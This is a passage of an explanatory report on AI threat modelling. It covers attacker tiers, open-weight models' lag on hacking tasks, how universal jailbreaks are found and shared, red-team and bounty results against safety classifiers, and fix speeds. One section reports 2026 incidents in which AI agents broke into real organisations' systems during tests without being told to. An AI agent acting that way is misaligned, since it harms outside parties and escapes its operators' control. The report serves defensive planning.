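Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, which allows 12,500 profiles. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone for several months, with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. This person would be an OC1 attacker by money and headcount, but an OC3 attacker by time. Another example is a criminal group of five people with more money and more skill with AI, but little knowledge of their target and only a few days to spend on it.

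The difference affects how a developer should test a model. The student already knows the subject, so Zhang recommends testing whether the model helps similarly knowledgeable people plan. For the criminal group, the test should check whether the model supplies the knowledge they lack. A developer who described both attackers as "moderately capable" might run the same test for each.

Such profiles are hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the student as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which matches the lowest tier of technical skill, but places the student in the second tier, for people who run their own models. Some of the evidence behind the tiers is also old. The boundaries for money are based largely on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. AI may change what attackers can do with the same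 amount of money.

Even an imperfect attacker profile is better than what many developers publish. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI companies in April 2026. One company, Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for the risks Zhang examined. A company can hire a red team that resembles Magic's undergraduate, or allow for the differences between the team and the attacker as NIST advises, but "well-resourced" is too vague a description for it to do either.

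### How attackers move up without learning anything

Attackers can get better results without learning more, because once an expert has put the difficult work into a tool, everyone who has the tool benefits. Security professionals have long sold toolkits for testing networks, and RAND notes that people with very little expertise use these toolkits to search systems for many known weaknesses.

AI models extend this to work that nobody has packaged in advance. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only an internet search. Both groups have the same prior knowledge on Zhang's scale, because it excludes anything AI can provide. A developer who uses the scale therefore has to add the model's contribution separately and update it when better models appear. The trial tested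 knowledge, and an attacker would also need practical skill.

Amateurs can now afford some kinds of attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by an AI research group, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, the whole budget of an amateur (OC1) operation. That figure does not include the skill of the researchers who set up the experiment, and such an attack loses its value once users update.

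A beginner still can't rely on a model to complete an entire operation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and takes an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for such work, stalled at about step 11. Each run cost an estimated $46, so $1,000 would pay for 21 runs. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

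Tools of this kind give attackers skill and labour, so an amateur with a very good model may do the technical work of an OC2 or OC3 attacker. They do not supply an employee's badge, legal protection from a government or the ability to intercept a phone company's traffic. These all matter at RAND's higher levels, so the amateur would still not match an intelligence service.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

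An open-weight model's safeguards do little to stop an attacker. AISI's testers met few refusals from the open-weight models they examined, and got past those by trying again. Any attacker can therefore have the capability of today's best closed model, without safeguards, from roughly the date an open-weight model matches it.

Researchers usually estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the time between the two releases. AISI did this for cyberattack skills, and Epoch AI did it for both cyberattack skills and general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

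| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyberattack tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of general capability | 4 months on average since January |
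| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The cyber estimates of four to seven months are the most relevant to an assumption about hacking. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's October figure does not continue that trend, but it comes from a different test.

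How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Developers' own results can make the gap look even smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's broader index, however, puts the same model at least half a year behind.

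A short delay can also hide a large difference in ability if the best models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those advances.

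Suppose the email company tests its filter on 1 January with attacks written by the best closed model, which was released the previous 1 October. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, attackers will get an equally good one sometime between 1 February and 1 May. The company's threat model for the year should therefore assume that attackers have such a model for at least the last eight months. Counting from the test instead of the closed model's release would make these dates three months too late.

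Hardware soon stops being an obstacle as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Attackers who buy stolen access or have a working jailbreak can use the closed model now, so the delay before an open-weight model catches up is the most time a developer should count on.

### The case for planning against a stronger attacker

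These findings support a common argument for assuming a more capable attacker than the one a developer faces today:

1. Attackers' tools improve, and they spread to people with less skill.
2. Good defences take time to build.
3. Assuming too weak an attacker costs more than assuming too strong a one.
4. A developer should therefore plan for the tier above today's.

There is good evidence that tools spread, and attackers are already using open ones. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found in August that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But someone who counts only marginal risk, the risk that a particular model adds, can accept this evidence and still conclude that stricter safeguards on a closed model prevent very little harm if criminals can download an equally good one.

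That objection works for some kinds of misuse, but not for attacks on the system itself, because a law firm loses its files whichever model the thief used. It is also weaker while a closed model is ahead, since criminals then have no equal substitute. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. A model may add almost nothing for an expert and a great deal for a beginner, so two companies that assume different attackers will reach different estimates for the same model. Zhang argues that comparing such estimates first requires a shared description of the attacker.

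Marginal risk can also mislead when releases follow one another closely. Suppose each of ten new open-weight models raises the risk by 10% compared with the model before it. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6.

The premise that defences are slow is true mainly of expensive ones. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the measures might take years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design that would meet SL5, but its drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators can't freely change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top levels to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. Attackers can move much faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.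 On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Other defences are quick to build. The email company could probably require approval for new recipients within a few weeks, and it gains little by doing so a year early. It can decide when to start on each defence by comparing how long the defence takes to build with how much warning it expects. If it expects four months' warning before an open-weight model reaches a certain ability, it can wait to build anything that takes one month, but it has to start now on anything that takes a year.

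Whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate an attacker depends on the asset. A company can't recover stolen weights, but it can usually fix a weak filter after an incident. Strong defences also cost money every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose preparing for the next tier would cost the email company $300,000 a year and prevent a $5 million loss. The preparation is worth paying for if the yearly chance of that loss is above 6%. If the extra checks also drive away honest customers worth $500,000 a year, the chance has to be above 16%.

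RAND's experts disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Some thought the limits would be very useful and would barely affect legitimate work. Others expected them to severely harm legitimate work without stopping thieves.

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) explains why experience is a poor guide to how strong an attacker to assume. A successful attack proves that defences were too weak, but nothing a company can observe proves that a particular defence was unnecessary. If no attack comes, the defence may have deterred an attacker, or there may never have been one. New information can therefore justify adding defences but never removing them, and a company has no systematic way to decide which matter most. RAND's reasons for expecting to underestimate attackers are open to the same criticism. RAND says that most advanced attacks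 never become public, which is probably true, but that argument would justify assuming an attacker of any tier.

A developer can avoid part of Herley's problem by making narrower claims. "We need SL4" is impossible to refute, but the developer can test the claim that "a skilled professional with $10,000 and three weeks can get a customer's file out of this product" by hiring such a person, although one failed attempt would be weak evidence against it. The developer can also state in advance what would make it relax a defence. For example, it might drop an expensive measure if no open-weight model has passed a certain test by the end of the year.

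What remains of the argument supports raising only some assumptions about the attacker. Planning for "the tier above" is too crude, because for a company at OC2 it means assuming a hundred times the budget, ten people instead of one, and insiders. Better tools mostly raise an attacker's technical skill, knowledge and speed. The email company could raise those three for next year and keep today's assumptions about money and physical access, unless it has a separate reason to change them.

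### What real attackers have done

Two studies from before the current generation of AI agents suggest that researchers tended to assume too strong an attacker. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether the abilities assumed in the six most studied attacks on AI were realistic for the systems they used. Each attack was possible against some systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information about a system that outsiders seldom have.

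Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar point about methods in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Many academic attacks compute a gradient, which shows how to change an input to fool a model most efficiently. The paper's case studies indicated that real attackers preferred simple tricks. For instance, some makers of fake login pages altered a company's logo until an automated detector no longer recognised it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended that threat models account for what an attack costs, because an attacker has no reason to use a sophisticated method when a cheaper one works.

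Neither study shows that developers can assume weak attackers. A survey of practitioners describes how companies use AI, including what they reveal about it, but provides little evidence of what attackers will try. Case studies include only attacks that somebody noticed, and sophisticated attacks may be harder to notice.

The point about information is the most outdated. Many companies now build products on open-weight models, as the email company may have done, and an attacker can download the same model and study it in private. The attacker still won't have the company's extra training or its standing instructions, but it is now realistic to assume they know the underlying model in detail.

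Attackers still seem to prefer simple methods, since the AI agents that the NCSC described in November 2026 were exploiting familiar weaknesses. This fits with what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found, that even amateurs can use many of the routes to a company's secrets. A stronger attacker next year may be one who tries every ordinary weakness in a single night, and for most companies this is a better attacker to assume than one who invents a new kind of attack.

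### When nobody intended an attack

RAND's tiers all describe people with a goal, but in 2026 several AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The best documented case is the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July.

Other organisations then disclosed incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during a test, and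 *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In October, AISI described one of its tests, in which a Claude model had submitted malicious code to a real software project, and said that no harm resulted.

These cases don't show how often an ordinary assistant would do the same, because the agents were mostly working on hacking tasks and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for its test. The count is also incomplete, since much of the information comes from the organisations that ran the tests, and they can report only what they noticed.

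They do show that a list of attackers should include some that have no motive. Such an agent doesn't weigh the value of a target against the effort of attacking it, so a company can't assume that it is safe because it has little worth stealing. Account bans and the threat of prosecution won't deter the agent either. It may have very large resources, because it runs on the computers of the company testing it. In Zhang's terms, the agent at Hugging Face combined extensive infrastructure with a time horizon of under a week, an unusual combination for a human attacker.

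An agent can also threaten the company that runs it. Its closest match on RAND's scale is an insider, who has modest resources but good access. RAND places insiders in OC3 and notes that a threat model for SL2 leaves them out. If a company has prepared only for SL2 and then gives an agent access to its files and servers, it has added a potential attacker that its threat model excludes.

Security specialists have begun to treat AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on as a subject of its own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank possible projects. Threat models for such systems came fifth for cost-effectiveness but did not reach the top ten for importance. The report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell related services.

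Defenders can use similar models against such an agent. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web. A company that relies on this defence should assume that the attacker's model may be several months ahead of its own.

The email company can add its own assistant to the list of attackers without guessing its goals. The entry would record what the assistant can reach, how many actions it can take in an hour, and how long it can run before a person reviews its actions. If the assistant can read every file and send 1,000 messages an hour, and staff check its log once a day, the company should assume that a mistake could produce 24,000 messages before anyone stops it.

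## When one attacker's discovery serves many others

Suppose 200 attackers are looking for a way past the email company's filter, and each has a 1% chance of finding one in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds within a month is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, and on average two do. If those two share what they found, all 200 attackers can use it instead of only two.

A shared discovery is an attack method that one person finds and others can use without repeating the work. Sharing doesn't change the chance that somebody finds it, which is 87% either way, so a company that calculates only the chance of a first success will miss the effect of sharing.

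Sharing also makes risk grow faster with the number of attackers. Ten attackers together have a 9.6% chance of a discovery in a month, so if they share discoveries, about one person can get through on average. With 20 attackers, the chance is 18% and the average is 3.6 people. Doubling the number of attackers nearly quadruples the average, instead of only doubling it as it would without sharing, because twice as many people are searching and twice as many benefit from a discovery.

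A measured success rate can suddenly become useless for the same reason. The company's filter lets through one hostile message in a million, so a million hostile messages a week produce about one success. If somebody publishes a method that gets past the filter half the time, a million messages that use it produce about 500,000. The original measurement was correct, but only for attackers who did not know the method.

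### What makes a discovery spread

A jailbreak that works on only one request is of little use to anyone with a different request, so universal jailbreaks are most worth sharing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares them to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model.

Developers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. In the tests that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to every one of eight or ten questions. OpenAI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbreak that gets answers to seven out of eight questions is not universal, though most attackers would still find it useful. A threat model should therefore include the definition of "universal" along with any count of universal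 jailbreaks.

In its July safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It reasoned that the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. That is true only if a single failure ends the attack, for example because OpenAI bans the account. In that case, an attacker who gets past the safeguards 90% of the time would complete 50 exchanges in a row about once in 190 tries. If the attacker could repeat refused requests, the same attack would take about 56 requests on average. The case for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks therefore depends on how quickly the developer reacts to failed attempts.

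OpenAI's next threat model, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), is more cautious. It still prioritizes broadly reusable attacks, but a jailbreak for a single task stays in scope if it enables an important step of a severe attack.

Attackers have less reason to pass on a jailbreak that makes the model worse at its work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this loss with Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But developers can't rely on such losses to discourage sharing. GPT-5.6 scored 83.0% on a set of hacking tasks with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and 83.6% without it.

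Some discoveries also carry over to other models. OpenAI collected jailbreaks that AI attackers had written against its earlier models and tried them on newer ones, without the filters that protect the finished products. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber requests and 10% of the most severe biological ones, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and 98%. Half of the jailbreaks came from an AI attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply memorised them. But GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, refused only 73% of the severe biological requests. A company that offers several models should assume that a jailbreak that fails on the best protected one may still work on another.

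Finally, a discovery spreads only if the person who made it sells or publishes it. Developers try to buy discoveries first. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). If 200 attackers would each pay $500 for the same method, a seller could earn $100,000, and the bounty would appeal mainly to people who don't want to deal with criminals. Sellers also have a reason to keep the method from the developer, since a fix makes it worthless. A discovery that is sold may therefore reach fewer people than a published one but keep working longer.

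### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined. A developer should therefore assume that one exists in its own system, and estimate how long somebody will take to find it.

AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, a 40-fold increase. Sharing explains part of the increase, because the expert used a publicly known flaw against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. That difficulty protects the developer only until an expert publishes an attack, after which the next attacker may again need only minutes.

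The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the request and on how people access the model. For one model, AISI needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes. More capable models were hardly any more resistant to attack than weaker ones, so a developer can't expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak without extra work on safeguards.

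Jailbreaks for cyber misuse took a similar time to find in 2026 tests. In April, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. In July, they found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI had already run its own automated search for universal jailbreaks for more than 700,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. AISI's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

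The results for GPT-6 Astra were better. Four private red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which the company took steps to block, so the four teams' failure did not show that none existed.

A few experts are a poor model of a large crowd of attackers. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which 339 participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, while classifiers (AI filters) checked its inputs and outputs. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. In an earlier bounty programme, 183 people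 spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

One universal jailbreak among 339 people in a week is a rate of about 1.3% per person per month, close to the 1% assumed for the email company's attackers. But a single success is a weak basis for estimating a rate. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In other ways it was harder, because real attackers have more than a week, and participants had little reason to help each other while competing for prizes.

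Cunningham and colleagues have since tested four versions of these classifiers, again with people paid to break them. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
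|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for a serious flaw |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the serious flaw |

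The final version has the best record, but it also faced the fewest attempts, 198,000 in about 1,700 hours of work. At the earlier classifiers' rate, that many attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence that the final version is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, where the paid participants had found none.

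Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, so a developer learns more from people who keep trying to break a defence than from its high score on old jailbreaks.

### From first use to a working fix

Response time is the sum of three intervals: detection, from the first use of an attack until the developer notices it; fixing, from then until the developer has a change that works; and deployment, from then until that change protects every user. A threat model should give a separate figure for each interval. If detection takes 20 days, fixing takes two and deployment takes one, halving the fix time saves one day out of 23.

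In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can block jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then tried to write 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers retrained an input filter on the results. Further attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from the variations. About 12% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variations.

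"Rapid" here means that the defender needs few examples; the study did not measure how many hours or days a developer takes to respond. It also assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards, so it provides no evidence about detection. The models it protected date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers chose the altered attacks themselves. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks around it. A 15-fold reduction also helps less against automated attacks, because attackers can offset it by making 15 times as many attempts unless the developer limits attempts.

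A fix may also stop only the attack that prompted it. OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after further changes. OpenAI also worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but AISI couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that they blocked all the verified severe cyber jailbreaks from other outside testers, but this doesn't show that they stopped AISI's. The response time ends when a fix works, so a developer can't know its response time until it has tested the fix.

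For ordinary software, deployment is often the slowest step, and publishing a fix can help attackers exploit the flaw before users receive the update, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. If the email company takes two weeks to install updates to the software it depends on, it should assume that attackers can use the flaws for most of that time. It can repair its own filter faster because the filter runs on the company's servers, so one change updates it for all customers at once.

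### When a faster fix is worth more than a stronger safeguard

The number of times attackers use a discovery before the fix is

users of the discovery × attempts per user per day × days until the fix

If all 200 attackers learn of a method at once, each uses it 10 times a day, and the company needs 30 days to stop them, they use it 60,000 times. Two attackers who kept it secret would use it 600 times. To estimate the harm, the company multiplies the number of uses by the chance that each succeeds and the loss from each success.

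A quick fix prevents a larger share of attacks when news of the method takes time to spread. Suppose one person knows the method on the first day, the number doubles every day until it reaches 200, and each person uses it ten times a day. Without a fix, they would use it 46,550 times in 30 days. A fix at the end of the third day would prevent all but 70 of those uses.

A stronger safeguard instead helps by making attackers search longer before each discovery. If 200 attackers each have a 1% chance per month of making a discovery, the average wait is 15 days, and the search begins again after every fix. The table compares possible improvements by the number of uses per day, averaged over both the days of searching and the days until the fix.

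| Improvement | Average wait for a discovery | Time until the fix | Uses per day if all 200 learn at once | Uses per day if the number doubles daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 30 days | 1,333 | 1,034 |
| Safeguard twice as hard to break | 30 days | 30 days | 1,000 | 776 |
| Fix in half the time | 15 days | 15 days | 1,000 | 552 |
| Fix in six days | 15 days | 6 days | 571 | 30 |

If everyone learns of the method at once, doubling the wait between discoveries and halving the response time are worth the same, and the company should choose whichever is cheaper. If the news spreads gradually, halving the response time is worth more. If the company still took 30 days to respond, it would have to make discoveries about 100 times rarer to get down to 30 uses a day.

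These figures hold only if attackers start from nothing after each fix. If they can adapt the old method in a day or two, the company needs a broader fix or a stronger safeguard as well as a fast response. To respond within six days, the company must also notice an attack while few people are using it, when it is hardest to detect. Somebody who buys a method and uses it twice a day may go unnoticed for months.

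### When one success is enough

A fix can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. If a thief wants one confidential file from a law firm, the harm is done as soon as the assistant sends it. Even with a three-day response and gradual spread, attackers use the method 70 times, and if half of those attempts succeed, they get 35 files. Peng and colleagues therefore caution against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

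OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker developing biological weapons would need repeated help with many separate steps, so frequent refusals and bans would get in the way. A developer that relies on this hypothesis should state how many answers it thinks an attacker needs. A fix within a week would interrupt a project that takes 100 answers over two months, but it would come too late if the attacker needs only five answers in one afternoon.

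AISI points out that developers can't patch a jailbreak in an open-weight model they no longer host, so a discovery remains useful for as long as people keep copies of the vulnerable version. The email company can still change the filters around its own copy.

The company's rule that customers must approve files sent to new addresses matters more once attackers share a discovery. Under the earlier assumptions, a thief had to send 200 million messages, costing $200,000, to get one file. If a published method gets half of all messages past the filter, while the model still obeys half of those and one customer in 100 still approves, the thief needs only 400 messages, costing 40 cents. But about 100 of those messages lead to approval requests, and customers refuse 99 of them. If the company treats several such refusals in a short time as an alarm, it has a good chance of stopping the thief before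 any customer approves.

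## How far ahead a threat model must look

A quick fix limits the harm from an attack only while the developer can still change the system under attack. The email company can change its filter within hours, but a developer can't change a copy of a model on a stranger's computer. The planning horizon, the period a threat model's assumptions have to cover, should therefore depend on how long a decision would take to undo.

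### What a developer can still undo

Undoing a decision takes time because the developer has to change the product, and anything attackers have already taken may stay harmful after the change.

| What is exposed | What the developer can change afterwards | Shortest sensible horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's own servers | The model, its filters and its accounts, within days | Until the next review, plus the days a change takes |
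| An agent built into customers' systems | Its own software, although customers then have to adapt theirs | Until the next review, plus the notice customers need |
| Stolen weights | Nothing about the thief's copy | Until the copy no longer gives the thief any advantage |
| An open-weight release | Nothing about anyone's copy | As long as anyone might use the model for harm |

If the email company reviews its threat model every three months and needs a week to change its filter, its assumptions about the filter have to hold for a little over three months. Its predictions about next year can be wrong, as long as it notices in time to change the filter.

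An agent that customers rely on is harder to change. Suppose an accounting firm relies on the assistant to pay its staff. The email company could switch payments off in an hour, but then the staff would not get their wages. If the contract requires 12 months' notice before the company removes a feature, the threat model for payments has to cover about 15 months.

How far ahead a threat model must look for stolen weights depends on what the thief wants. A thief who wants a better hacking tool may lose the advantage within a year, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Stolen weights can stay useful longer for other purposes, such as extracting private data. The email company trained its model on office correspondence, and a model can memorise parts of its training data, so the weights could still expose a customer's private letters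 after better models come out.

A developer who releases open weights has to consider attackers several years in the future. The model may become more dangerous over time because people can retrain it or connect it to better tools, so tests on release day measure only what it can do with the tools available then. If the developer expects newer models to make this one irrelevant, that should be listed in the threat model as an assumption, because it is a forecast about what other companies will do.

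### Planning for future attackers in cryptography

Cryptographers have long had to plan years ahead, because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and break the encryption later. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul worked out how long a key must be to keep a message secret until a given year. They started from DES, the US standard cipher, whose 56-bit key had been strong enough in 1982. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Under these assumptions, the computing power an attacker can afford grows by a factor of 2^(12/18) × 2^(1/10), or about 1.7, each year.

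Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the key length needed in year y is about

56 + 0.77 × (y − 1982)

For 2026 this gives 90 bits. For RSA, a widely used system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better mathematics would halve the computation needed for an attack every 18 months. The attacker's reach therefore grows 2.7-fold a year, or about 20,000-fold in a decade, compared with 200-fold without mathematical progress. A reader who disagrees with one of these rates can replace it and recalculate. However, the method is based on steady progress, so a single unexpected discovery could make its dates wrong.

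The mathematician Michele Mosca added the time it takes to change systems. Mosca was concerned with quantum computers, which could break RSA if somebody builds a large enough one. An organisation should worry if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its information must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to migrate to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption.

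Suppose a law firm's mail must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes four, and the old encryption will last another 12. Secrecy and migration add up to 14 years, two more than the old encryption will last. Mail sent during the last two years of migration will still be sensitive when attackers can read it, so the firm should finish in two years instead of four. If a new discovery cuts the old encryption's remaining life to five years, the firm would have had to finish migrating five years ago. Migrating faster can still protect future mail, but not mail from the last five years that somebody may have recorded.

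### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Suppose an AI developer must keep its weights secret for two years and needs three years to build security against a leading state. It expects such a state to be able to steal the weights four years from now. Two plus three is more than four, so Mosca's inequality indicates a problem.

But a thief can't usually record weights now and unlock them later. If nobody has copied them by the time the new security is ready, the developer has lost nothing. This model's weights are in danger only if

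Z < X and Z < Y

The attacker has to reach the weights while they are still valuable and before the new security is finished. Neither condition holds in this example, but both would if the state could steal the weights in one year.

Encrypted copies are an exception, because a thief who takes an encrypted backup can wait for the encryption to fail, just as an eavesdropper can with recorded mail. The developer should therefore use Mosca's original inequality for backups and network traffic, and the stricter pair of conditions for weights on its running servers.

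Safeguards fit the comparison less well. Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work while barely affecting honest users, and no filter setting does the same. A filter also has no single date on which it breaks, because a few hostile messages get through from the first day. Z therefore has to be the time until successes pass a stated rate, such as 100 a week. With an open-weight release, Y is infinite because the developer can never migrate other people's copies, so the developer can apply the inequality only before release.

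### A deadline that moved

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch to NIST's post-quantum standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the NIST standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

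In Mosca's terms, they cut Y, the only one of the three numbers they fully control. They did not give a new value for Z, name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so other companies can't repeat the calculation. Outsiders can still use the decision itself, because two companies that know the details concluded that several years was too slow for their own systems. This is indirect evidence, since both also had reasons to be seen supporting the government's call for faster migration.

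The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on 2 December. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Mosca's inequality shows how both statements could be true. An attack that is still years away is not immediate, but it already threatens information that has to stay secret for decades.

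The case also shows the value of wording an assumption as a dated claim about what attackers can do. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed, so "this encryption has no mathematical flaw" was false from the start. "No attacker will be able to exploit a flaw before 2035" could have been a reasonable assumption until recently, and a company can revise the date.

The companies have restricted access to the findings, which may delay attackers for an unknown time. They acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the two teams found the same weaknesses, it would be unwise to assume that a third will need many years to find them.

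### Extending a measured trend

To estimate Z, a forecaster can measure what AI models can do at several dates and extend the trend. AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results from The Last Ones, the 32-step network on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 later stalled. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six of ten. The difference may be due to chance, because two equally good models given ten attempts each would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five.

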